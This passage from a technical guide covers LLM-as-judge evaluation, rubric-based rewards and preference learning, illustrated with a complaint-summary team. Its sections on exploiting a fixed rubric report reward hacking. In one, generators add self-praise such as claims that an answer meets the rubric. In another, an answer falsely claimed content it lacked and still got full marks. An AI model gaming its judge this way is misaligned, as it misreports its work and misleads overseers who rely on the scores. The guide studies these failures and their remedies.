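The table gives the changes from the original rubric on the remaining data, with 95% intervals. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between the judges. The measure of agreement with people differs by dataset.

| Dataset | Change in agreement between judges | Change in agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| *SummEval* | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
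| *USR* | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

On *SummEval*, clarifying the disputed clauses made the judges more consistent with one another. The control edits didn't, so the choice of clauses mattered. But the study detected no improvement in the judges' agreement with the experts. On HealthBench and *USR*, none of the changes was significant after correction for the nine main tests. The editor had changed only five of the 34 HealthBench criteria, covering 15% of the test items, which left little room for an effect there.

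On all three datasets, the judges agreed with people slightly less after edits to the disputed clauses than after the control edits, but each difference could be due to chance. A small improvement on SummEval is also possible, since the interval for agreement with the experts extends to +0.021. Three of the five judges came from the same Claude family as the editor, which may have helped them interpret its wording similarly.

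This probably happens because the editor can't tell which reading of an ambiguous clause the human graders used. At the complaints desk, judges might disagree about whether "by the end of the week" counts as a deadline. An editor could settle this by requiring an exact date, but then all five judges would consistently fail summaries that the manager considers fine. Han and Kim suggest using the judges' disagreement to find unclear clauses, then using human labels or the original instructions to resolve them. For the complaints team, that would mean asking the manager one question about deadlines.

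Judges of quite different designs also make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch examined Jev's 84 most confident wrong verdicts on graded scales, 12 from each of seven datasets. The three LLM judges repeated Jev's wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with about 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. Some of these errors may be matters of opinion, since the raters themselves had disagreed about 62 of the 72 items from datasets with several raters per item.

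These shared errors limit what a second judge can add. In a cascade, a cheap judge decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a more expensive one. Cascades that started with Jev and fell back on one of the low-priced LLM judges were at most 2.7 points more accurate than the best single judge, even when the researchers chose the confidence threshold on the test data itself. However, on seven of the nine sets, a cascade could match the best LLM judge for less than half the cost. Taking the middle verdict of several judges was never significantly more accurate than using the most accurate one.

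A complaints team that sends its managers only the summaries that judges disagree on will therefore miss many errors. The managers also need to see a random sample of the summaries that all the judges agree on.

### Judging long documents

Most tests of judges use outputs of a few hundred words. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected expert judgments on research reports, scientific surveys, creative writing and other texts averaging about 9,250 tokens (very roughly 7,000 words). They tested eight judges, including GPT-5.2 and Kimi-K2.6, with and without a rubric, and with and without reference material such as an expert's report.

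The best combination, Qwen3-Max with references, agreed with the experts 67.4% of the time. The average over all 32 combinations was 56.4%, where guessing between two outputs would give 50%. Stronger models have appeared since, so these figures may understate what a current judge can do.

Rubrics raised judges' average accuracy from 54.8% to 70.8% on one set of research reports, but lowered it on the content of scientific surveys and on medical reviews. References raised accuracy from 54.9% to 81.7% when judges had to check whether a final answer was correct. Overall, judges did slightly worse with both a rubric and references than with references alone. Accuracy fell with length on some sets but not on others, so length itself didn't explain the difficulty.

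One of the failures could easily happen with complaint summaries. A user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation was uncertain. The response contained about 12,000 tokens of well-organised background but only a few sentences about the orientation. Qwen3-Max scored it 9.26, while people gave it 5.87. A summary that covers every event in a thread but barely mentions the refund has the same fault, and a separate criterion for the customer's request is a good defence against it.

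### Judging research proposals

Some standards are hard even for experts to apply. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose correctly 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for the researchers. Almost all the other models scored within the range expected from guessing.

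Ten researchers scored 135 model-written proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each proposal. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussion, one researcher's preference matched that of others only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Among judgments that researchers made after discussion and with strong confidence, agreement was 68%. Baig and colleagues kept only these judgments, and only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs.

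The discussions showed why people had disagreed. In 17% of cases, one of them had misread the proposal, which a second look can fix. In 23%, they expected different results from a technique, and in 21% they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently, and rewording a rubric would not remove those differences.

The 77% is an estimate. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so Baig and colleagues drew a score for each proposal from researchers who hadn't discussed it with the original rater. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%. The models' scores have margins of error of about 10 points, so the test is too small to rank the models reliably.

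Reversing the order of the proposals changed the probability the models gave to one of them by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, against the rubric's instructions. Hiding that question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5's score rose from 48% at its lowest reasoning effort setting to 60% at its highest.

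Labelled examples gave mixed results, as they had for *Autorubric*. With examples in the prompt, models often relied on crude rules, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher tended to like. The complaints team should check its judge's explanations for similar rules. If every passing example happens to mention a refund, the judge may treat the word "refund" as a reason to pass.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor the models in *TASTE* had a fair chance to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes to read 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them, which is about ten minutes per proposal. The models wrote little and couldn't search the web. More time might improve both the labels and the models' choices, so the 17-point gap applies only to quick judgments. A duty manager also judges quickly, but finds out by the afternoon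 whether a summary left out something that mattered.

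## Turning criteria into training targets for the generator

A judge that agrees with the duty managers lets the complaints team measure the quality of its summaries. To improve them, the team can first put the rubric in the generator's prompt, which needs no training. If too many summaries still fail, the team can train the generator in one of three ways.

| Route | What goes in | What the generator learns from |
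|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on written outputs | Threads, each with a summary that a person wrote or corrected | Every word of that summary |
| Fine-tuning on filtered outputs | Threads, several generated summaries of each, and the judge | Every word of the best summary |
| Reinforcement learning | Threads and the judge | One score for each summary it writes |

Each route produces a generator with new weights that should meet the criteria without seeing them.

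### Fine-tuning on good outputs

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability that the generator assigns to each word in a target summary, given the thread and the words before it. The criteria affect training only through the choice of target. To make a target, a manager might take a generated draft, add a missing deadline, cut an apology, and check the result against the rubric. Editing a draft is usually quicker than writing from scratch, and it keeps what the model already does well.

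The second route uses the judge in place of the editor. *RubricHub* (2026) has several models answer each prompt and a grader score each answer as a share of the maximum. It keeps the highest-scoring answer if that score exceeds a threshold, and otherwise discards the prompt. Suppose the complaints team sets the threshold at 0.8, and four summaries of a thread score 3/6, 4/6, 4/6 and 6/6. The team would train on the summary that scored 6/6. If the best had scored 4/6, the thread would be discarded. Difficult threads are the most likely to be discarded, so the generator would have the fewest training examples of the threads it handles worst. Instead of discarding those threads, the managers could edit the best summary of each.

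The candidates can also come from the generator. *DR Tulu* (2025), a project on training a research assistant, sampled outputs from its fine-tuned model and kept those that scored above 0.6 on both rubric coverage and citation precision. Training on these outputs improved the model, but reinforcement learning produced better final results when it started from the model without this extra training.

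Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *OPD Before RL* that longer fine-tuning led to lower scores after reinforcement learning for two of their three models. Fine-tuning may narrow the range of answers a model produces, which leaves fewer for reinforcement learning to select from.

### A reward from the criteria

In reinforcement learning, the generator writes its own summaries, the judge scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The reward, *r*, is usually the score defined earlier, the weighted share of criteria that the summary passes. With weights of 3 for the request, 2 for the deadline and 1 for spelling, a summary that fails only the deadline criterion gets a reward of (3 + 1)/(3 + 2 + 1), or 4/6.

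Most of the studies below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several outputs for the same input by subtracting the group's average reward from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If four summaries of a thread earn 6/6, 4/6, 3/6 and 1/6, the results are about 1.4, 0.3, −0.3 and −1.4. Training makes the first two summaries more likely and the last two less likely, with the largest changes for the best and the worst.

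If all four summaries earn the same reward, the generator learns nothing from them. Likewise, if every summary is spelt correctly, the spelling criterion adds the same amount to each reward and doesn't affect the ranking. *RuACT* (2026) found that in 60.88% of the cases where it applied a criterion to a prompt's outputs, they all passed or all failed. Its method splits a criterion that every output passes into narrower ones. When every output fails a criterion, the generator instead learns from an answer written with that criterion as guidance.

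### Rubrics as Rewards

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. GPT-4o and o3-mini used a reference answer to write a rubric for each prompt, with 7.5 criteria on average. One medical rubric required the answer to recommend about 150 mEq of sodium bicarbonate over the first four hours. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and those about avoiding a known pitfall 0.9. The generator, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini judged them.

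Gunjal and colleagues compared the weighted share with a reward based on a single score from 1 to 10, which the judge gave after reading the whole rubric. The single score worked best overall. Its relative improvement over a reward from a judge with no rubric was up to 31% on HealthBench, whose rubrics physicians wrote, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

A further experiment used about 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 others for testing. All the rubric rewards in this table use the single score.

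| Training method | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4 |
| Reward from a judge with no rubric | 23.9 |
| Reward from a judge with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Reward from a model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| Reward from a human-written rubric | 34.8 |
| Reward from a model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9 |

A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer worked hardly better than giving the judge the reference answer directly. The exact weights mattered little. In another test, removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%.

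The HealthBench gains are probably overstated. GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the test, so some of the improvement may come from answers that suit this judge. The comparison with fine-tuning also gives reinforcement learning an advantage, since the test uses the same kind of criteria as the reward. The GPQA-Diamond result is more convincing because those questions have correct answers.

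A fixed list of generic criteria, such as "response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each prompt. The complaints team also uses the same rubric for every thread, but its criteria are specific to the task, so they should work better than a generic list.

A small dataset can produce some improvement. Rao and Callison-Burch trained a 4-billion-parameter model on four-fifths of a set of 402 prompts, each with about seven expert-written criteria. The average score on the held-out prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795, and answers became 33% shorter. The gain is slightly overstated because they also used the held-out prompts to choose which version to keep.

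### When a criterion should be a gate

A weighted sum lets an output make up for one failure with other passes. A summary that omits the request but gives the deadline and is spelt correctly scores 3/6, the same as one that states the request but fails the other two criteria. The manager can act only on the second. If the team added three minor criteria with a weight of 1 each, a summary could score 6/9 without stating the request.

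A gate prevents this by making the whole reward depend on the essential criterion:

$$r = z_{\text{request}} \cdot \frac{\sum_j w_j z_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

A summary that omits the request now earns 0, whatever else it contains. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to describe images faithfully, uses the opposite gate, in which one confirmed serious fault cancels all other credit.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics using a weighted sum. The model's score on HealthBench's detailed rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score on physician-consensus criteria that were not used in training, such as whether an answer clearly states an emergency referral, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In reply to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria that applied.

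The researchers could see the problem before training. They edited answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming an extra item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. The complaints team can run the same check on just a few dozen good summaries by deleting the request from each and measuring how much the reward falls.

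To address this, ProRubric puts related criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the output meets all its criteria. Suppose the complaints team groups the request and the deadline, with a combined weight of 5, and leaves spelling on its own. If the generator meets the two grouped criteria independently, with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, the group contributes (5/6)*p*₁*p*₂ to the expected reward.

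Grouping rewards the generator most for fixing whatever it usually leaves out. Suppose the generator states the request 90% of the time and the deadline 20% of the time. With grouping, raising the deadline figure by 10 points adds 0.075 to the expected reward, compared with 0.033 under the ordinary sum. Raising the request figure by 10 points adds 0.017 instead of 0.05.

ProRubric raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8, and the score on the detailed rubrics to 35.0. Grouping the original criteria without rewriting them reached 34.9 on the physicians' criteria. Strict gates weren't essential, since partial credit within each group reached 36.3 and a single score for the whole rubric reached 36.7. These results support moving away from a simple sum more than they support any particular replacement. All of these scores remained far below the untrained model's 54.1.

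Gates can also leave the generator with too little to learn from. When the researchers merged all the criteria into one group, every output in about two-thirds of the sets received the same reward. The complaints team should therefore use a gate only for faults that make a summary useless, and only if the generator already avoids them some of the time.

### Comparing outputs instead of scoring them

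Once most summaries pass most criteria, their scores are too similar to separate them well, even though a manager could still pick the best one. Several methods from 2026 therefore base the reward on comparisons between outputs.

*Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to list the differences between two outputs and turn them into weighted criteria for that pair. The judge then scores the comparison on each criterion from −2 to 2, and the weighted average becomes the reward. The system compares each output with a single reference output, since comparing every pair in a group of eight would take 28 comparisons. It can also use code checks, such as a word limit, as gates.

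Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MatrixReward*, do compare every pair, separately on each criterion. A summary that wins five of its seven comparisons on brevity, ties one and loses one has a win rate of 5.5/7, or 0.79. The method gives more weight to criteria whose win rates vary widely and don't duplicate those of other criteria, and combines this with the weights set in advance. It then measures how far each output's weighted win rates are from the best in the group on every criterion (*D*⁺) and from the worst (*D*⁻):

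$$r = \frac{D^-}{D^+ + D^-}$$

With Qwen3-8B as the generator, this method averaged 63.0 on four benchmarks of open-ended writing and chat, compared with 56.1 for the best method that scored outputs separately. Applying the same formulas to separate scores averaged 57.9, so most of the improvement came from the comparisons. But comparing every pair of eight outputs on three to five criteria takes 84 to 140 requests to the judge per prompt. Asking about all the criteria in one request per pair reduces this to 28 and still averaged 62.2.

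*RankBuffer* (2026) reduces the judging needed by reusing earlier outputs. It stores a ranked list of previous answers to each prompt, starting with four. The judge places each new answer on that list and directly compares only new answers that land in the same gap. Answers then receive evenly spaced rewards from −1 to 1 based on the final order. *RankBuffer* averaged 57.3 on its benchmarks, 3.8 points above the best method that scores answers separately. It nearly matched the strongest comparison method tested while using less than half as many judge tokens.

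Both studies used the same judge for training and testing, so the true gains may be smaller. In *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Han and colleagues (2026) measured very different gains with two test judges. They trained a chatbot with a new rubric for each conversation turn, so that it might earn rewards for reassurance early on and for practical help later. On one benchmark, it beat the strongest earlier method by 55 points when Gemini-2.5-Pro was the judge, but by 13 when GPT-5.5 was.

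One summary will rank first even when all eight summaries of a thread omit the request, so the complaints team would need a pass/fail check as well as the comparisons.

### How a generator exploits a fixed rubric

Training reinforces anything that earns a reward, including text that raises the judge's score without meeting the criteria. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) describes a pattern called self-praise, which other researchers had already noticed. The generator adds a sentence such as "The following advice is the most relevant", and the judge often scores the advice as relevant because of it. A complaint summary could similarly end with "This covers the customer's request and every promised deadline."

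A generator trained with rubric rewards can end up praising its own work in most of its answers. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on answers that a larger model had written with access to the rubric, then trained it with rubric rewards on science questions. After 600 steps, a search for phrases typical of self-praise flagged 75.2% of its answers. One answer described a derivation it didn't contain and claimed to be at least 7,000 words long and to meet the rubric. The judge gave it full marks. When the same judge regraded the flagged answers with an instruction to give no credit for such claims alone, the model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

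Self-praise exploits a judge's mistake, but a generator can also exploit gaps in a rubric that the judge applies correctly. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates these two problems. The experiment used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge on medical questions and examined criteria the generator had just started to pass. A panel of three stronger judges unanimously rejected 39% of these passes at first and 65% by the end of training.

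A better training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, kept this figure between 15% and 21%, but the answers still got worse in ways the rubric didn't cover. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while the same judges without it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. This is probably because 90.2% of the rubric weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% was for being correct or leaving something out. The complaints team's penalty for unsupported statements and its 80-word limit are therefore especially important during training.

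### Which remedies researchers have measured

*CARE* (2026) recommends rewriting a criterion that has a loophole and adding one where the rubric has a gap. Rezaei and colleagues' method, OnlineRubrics, automates the adding of criteria during training. At each step, it takes eight pairs of answers to a prompt, with one answer in each pair from the current generator and the other from an earlier version. The model o3-mini lists differences between the answers that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into new weighted criteria. After removing duplicates, the method adds about eight criteria to the human-written rubric for that prompt.

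Rezaei and colleagues justify this with a bound on the error in each training step. The difference between the ideal update and the actual one is at most a constant times the total weight of the criteria missing from the rubric. Adding a criterion that people care about therefore tightens the bound, but adding an irrelevant one does not.

The OnlineRubrics study trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,500 everyday prompts and compared its answers with a fixed set of answers on AlpacaEval. The model won 30.0% of comparisons before training, 46.4% after training with fixed human-written rubrics, and 55.0% after training with OnlineRubrics. Adjusted for answer length, the figures were 28.2%, 28.0% and 30.4%. The fixed rubrics' whole gain seems to have come from longer answers, and most of the gain from OnlineRubrics may have too. On a separate set of expert-written science and mathematics problems,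 OnlineRubrics raised the rubric score from 39.2 to 41.5. Some of the new criteria warned against padding and excessive lists, but these benchmark scores don't show whether self-praise became rarer.

Other researchers measured exploitation more directly. Their measures differ, so the rows of this table can't be compared with one another.

| Remedy | What the researchers measured | Without | With |
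|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger training judge (Mahmoud and colleagues) | New passes that the panel rejected, late in training | 65% | 15–21% |
| Grouped criteria (*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*) | Score on physicians' criteria | 26.0 | 36.8 |
| Different first stage of training (Wang and colleagues) | Answers flagged for self-praise | 75.2% | 1.7% |
| Random omission of criteria (Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*) | Stronger judge's score on science questions, late in training | 50.4 | 57.4 |

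Wang and colleagues' first stage replaces ordinary fine-tuning. The generator writes an answer without the rubric, and at each word a larger model that has the rubric gives its own probabilities for the next word. The generator is trained to match those probabilities, so it learns from its own attempts instead of copying finished answers. After reinforcement learning, regrading lowered the generator's score only from 0.894 to 0.889.

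Yang and colleagues drop a random 30–50% of the criteria at every step, so that no trick earns a reward every time. All the answers to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, which keeps their rewards comparable. This takes one line of code and no extra judging, but it only slows the decline. Without it, the stronger judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 67.5 near step 200 and had fallen 21.5 points by step 600. With half the criteria dropped, the score peaked at 69.8 and fell 16.4 points.

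Stopping near the peak would have helped far more than dropping criteria. The peak didn't show in the training judge's scores, which kept rising. Yang and colleagues found it by grading a separate set of prompts every 20 steps with a judge that cost 20 times as much. The complaints team could do the same with a stronger judge and have the managers label a sample of summaries from each promising version.

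### When fine-tuning is enough

Fine-tuning can match or beat reinforcement learning if the examples are good. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, Qwen3-4B scored 35.1 on HealthBench's detailed rubrics after fine-tuning on answers released with *RubricHub*, versus 31.9 after reinforcement learning on a weighted sum. On the physicians' criteria, the fine-tuned model scored 66.3, well above both the untrained model and every version trained with rewards. But fine-tuning can damage other abilities. An 8-billion-parameter model lost 12 points on GPQA-Diamond, though such a loss matters less if the model only summarises complaints.

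This contrasts with Gunjal and colleagues' poor result from fine-tuning on expert answers. One possible reason is that *RubricHub*'s method selects answers that meet its criteria, while the experts may not have written theirs with a rubric in mind. If so, the complaints team should check every example against its rubric, including those its managers write.

These comparisons don't establish that a few hundred examples are enough. The team can test this by having managers edit 300 summaries, which should take at most about 50 hours if editing a summary takes no longer than writing a new one. It can then fine-tune separate copies of the generator on 100, 200 and all 300, and have the managers label each copy's summaries of threads held out of training. If the pass rate is already good enough, the team can stop. If it is still rising between 200 and 300, editing more summaries is probably the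 best next step. If it has levelled off and summaries still leave out deadlines, the team has a good reason to try reinforcement learning.

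## Learning from preferences without writing criteria

The complaints team could also skip the rubric and train a reward model on the duty manager's choices between pairs of summaries. This approach, called preference learning, has been a standard way to train chatbots for years.

### From choices to scores

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each output has a score *r*, and that the chance of a person preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

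$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model and add a final layer that outputs one number. The model reads the thread and a summary, and training adjusts it to reduce the following loss, averaged over all the preference pairs:

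$$L = -\ln \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

If the model scores the manager's choice 1 point higher than the other summary, it gives that choice a probability of 73%, and the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If it scores the manager's choice 1 point lower, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31.

Only differences between scores count, so adding 10 to the score of every summary of a thread would change nothing. A score of 3 therefore doesn't mean a summary is good enough to use. To set a pass mark, the team would still need some pass/fail labels.

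### Training without a separate reward model

In the usual method, reinforcement learning then trains the generator to earn high scores without moving too far from a reference model, which is normally the generator before this training. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and β sets the penalty for it:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

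Here π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the generator writes summary *y* for thread *x*. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a team can train the generator on the preference pairs directly. Their derivation has four steps:

1. For any reward *r*, the best generator has a known form, π(*y*|*x*) = π_ref(*y*|*x*) e^(*r*/β) / *Z*(*x*). The term *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Calculating it would mean summing over every possible summary, which is impractical.
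2. Solving for the reward gives *r* = β ln(π/π_ref) + β ln *Z*(*x*).
3. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both summaries are of the same thread, so *Z*(*x*) cancels.
4. Putting this difference into the loss, with *y*₊ for the preferred summary and *y*₋ for the rejected one, gives

$$L = -\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+|x)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_-|x)}\right)$$

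With β at 0.1, a loss of 0.31 means that the preferred summary has become about 22,000 times as likely relative to the rejected one, which comes to only about 10% per word over a 100-word summary.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is much simpler to run because it needs no separate reward model and no sampling of new outputs during training. Rafailov and colleagues found it at least as effective as the usual method on summaries and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. But the generator learns only from summaries already in the dataset. If it starts to produce summaries that mention engineers' visits that never happened, nothing will correct this until somebody collects pairs that show the new fault.

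### The summarisation experiment of 2020

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) gave an early demonstration on a task close to the complaints team's, summarising posts from Reddit, where many authors end a long post with a short summary. The researchers collected 64,832 human comparisons, trained a reward model on them, and used its scores to train a generator.

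When a 1.3-billion-parameter generator was trained on people's comparisons of summaries, people preferred its summaries to writers' summaries of their own text 61% of the time. The rate was only 43% for a model ten times as large that had learned by imitating the writers' summaries. A 6.7-billion-parameter generator trained on the comparisons was still preferred about 65% of the time after an adjustment for its longer summaries.

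The reward model also detected small but important errors. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the largest reward model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. An equivalent test for the complaints desk would change "wants a refund" to "wants no refund" and check that the score falls.

The experiment still used some criteria. Stiennon and colleagues gave their labellers detailed instructions, training and regular feedback, because an earlier project had produced summaries that its labellers liked but its researchers considered poor. The labelling took thousands of hours, and training the larger generator took about 320 GPU-days. The team couldn't afford to have people write an equivalent number of high-quality summaries for comparison, so the result doesn't show that training on labellers' choices improves a generator more than training on good examples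 of the same cost.

### What one score hides

Suppose 60% of the people comparing summaries want a brief one and 40% want a full one. A reward model that fits their pooled choices will score the brief summary ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, above the full one. It would learn the same difference if every person chose the brief summary six times in ten, so the score doesn't show that there are two groups.

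Training can then turn this small difference into a nearly absolute rule. With β at 0.1, a difference of 0.41 multiplies the odds of a brief summary by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, according to the formula in the first step of the DPO derivation. A generator that used to write brief and full summaries equally often would then write brief ones 98% of the time, although 40% of its readers prefer full ones.

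Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but isn't part of the model's input. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthier families and prefer answers that don't mention a grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. This helps the majority slightly but badly harms the students who need the money.

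They also prove that, with hidden context, the Bradley-Terry model ranks outputs by their Borda count, which is the share of comparisons an output wins, averaged over all the other outputs. This ranking can contradict the majority's preference. Suppose 60% of raters rank a brief summary first, a medium one second and a full one last, while the other 40% rank medium first, full second and brief last. Most raters prefer brief to medium, but the reward model will score medium higher. Brief wins 60% of comparisons against each alternative, while medium wins 40% against brief and 100% against full, for an average of 70%. Medium may be a sensible compromise, but brief would have won if the team had left full summaries out of the comparisons.

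Siththaranjan and colleagues address this by predicting a range of scores for each output, where a wide range indicates disagreement. They tested the method on HH-RLHF, which combines choices based on helpfulness with choices based on avoiding harm. It detected the conflict between these two aims, and marking down outputs with a wide range made the reward model much less likely to prefer harmful answers that users had tricked a model into giving. The complaints team knows who made each choice, so it can simply add "for a duty manager" or "for an investigator" to the reward model's input, and the context is no longer hidden.

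### Optimising too far

A high score can reflect good quality or an error in the reward model, and picking the highest-scoring of many outputs selects for both. If quality and error are independent, normally distributed and have equal variance, an output that scores 2 points above average is expected to be only 1 point above average in quality.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect. Human labels would have been too expensive, so a large "gold" reward model played the part of the people. It labelled pairs of outputs, smaller reward models learned from those labels, and the researchers optimised against the smaller models while tracking the gold score. When they generated *n* outputs and kept the one with the highest score, the gold score followed

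$$R = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$$

where *a* and *b* depend on the reward model. Quality rises at first, peaks at *d* = *a*/2*b*, and is back where it started at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall. Independent, normally distributed errors would only slow the improvement and never reverse it, so the reward models must also have made errors of another kind, for example by scoring unusual outputs too highly.

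More data delays the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, Gao and colleagues' reward models did little better than chance. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, estimated how much each further comparison adds. They prove that, under simplified assumptions, the largest achievable improvement grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\; K)}$$

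where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence that the team allows. Once *K* is large enough, doubling the improvement means raising *M* to the fourth power, from a thousand comparisons to a trillion.

They then tested the formula with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, again using a large reward model in place of people. For their smallest reward model, a curve based on √(ln *M*) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, compared with 57.1% for a straight line. A curve based on ln *M* explained 99.0%, so the exact formula is less certain than the general finding that extra comparisons soon add very little. The trend also held when about a third of the labels were wrong.

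The formula also suggests how far to optimise. If the team picks the best of *N* summaries, *K* is roughly ln *N* − 1, so *N* should grow roughly in proportion to *M*. With a tenth of the data, the team should choose from about a tenth as many summaries. However, Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted existing outputs and didn't train a generator.

Removing the separate reward model doesn't prevent overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that win rates also rise and then fall under DPO and similar methods, and that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fits this pattern.

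### Biases in current reward models

Some errors that a generator can exploit are predictable. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, four of them among the best available and one older, on questions with known answers.

- **Length.** The older model favoured long answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove this bias, had the opposite fault and were more likely to prefer a short wrong answer to a correct one if the correct one was long.
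- **Uncertainty.** All five preferred a direct wrong answer to the same wrong answer with "I'm not entirely sure" in front of it. Adding this phrase to correct answers lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average.
- **Position.** All five favoured certain places in a list of options, with differences of 2% to 28%.
- **Agreement with the user.** The researchers took questions that a reward model had answered correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favoured the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases.
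- **Familiar style.** Scores rose or fell slightly depending on how closely an answer resembled the writing of particular language models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some of those models.

Because of the penalty for uncertainty, a reward model used at the complaints desk may score an accurate summary such as "The thread doesn't make clear what she wants" below a confident guess.

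Fein and colleagues reduced the first three biases without retraining. To correct for length, for example, they averaged a reward model's internal activations over long answers and over short ones, and took the difference as a direction **p**. They then removed the part of each new activation **h** that lies along it:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p} \cdot \mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

Correcting all three biases together hardly affected the models' general accuracy, which went from 70.1% to 69.3% on RewardBench 2. The correction didn't work for agreement with the user, because removing that direction also made the models less likely to agree when the user was right. The researchers also don't expect such a simple correction to remove the preference for familiar styles. A team also has to suspect a bias before it can build a correction, because it can't find biases by reading the reward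 model.

### Qualities that people recognise but can't state

A major advantage of preference learning over a rubric is that nobody has to think of the criteria. Chen and colleagues' survey of rubrics cites a proof that any fixed, finite list of criteria completely misses some possible standard of quality. The survey uses this as an argument against single scores, but it seems to apply at least as much to written rubrics.

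*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tests this approach on fiction. It pairs stories that Reddit users wrote for the same prompt and treats the story with clearly more votes as the preferred one. A reward model trained on 43,827 pairs picked the preferred story in 78% of new pairs. The best prompted judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 73%, even though the researchers had chosen its prompt from five candidates.

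When they read 50 of the pairs, they found that the winners often had an unexpected twist or surprising humour. A rubric could require a twist, but it could hardly specify in advance which twists would work. Putting reasons into words may even lead to worse choices. Reward models that picked a story directly also reached 78%, but those that first wrote out their reasoning reached only 72%.

Older stories have had more time to collect votes, so the researchers kept only pairs in which the more popular story was also the newer one. They also balanced the lengths of winners and losers. Without either step, a small reward model trained on 395,000 pairs levelled off at 65%.

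Other work on writing gives preference learning some support:

- *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) trained reward models on professional writers' edits, treating the edited version as the better one. These models led a benchmark of writing quality on which leading language models and existing reward models scored close to chance.
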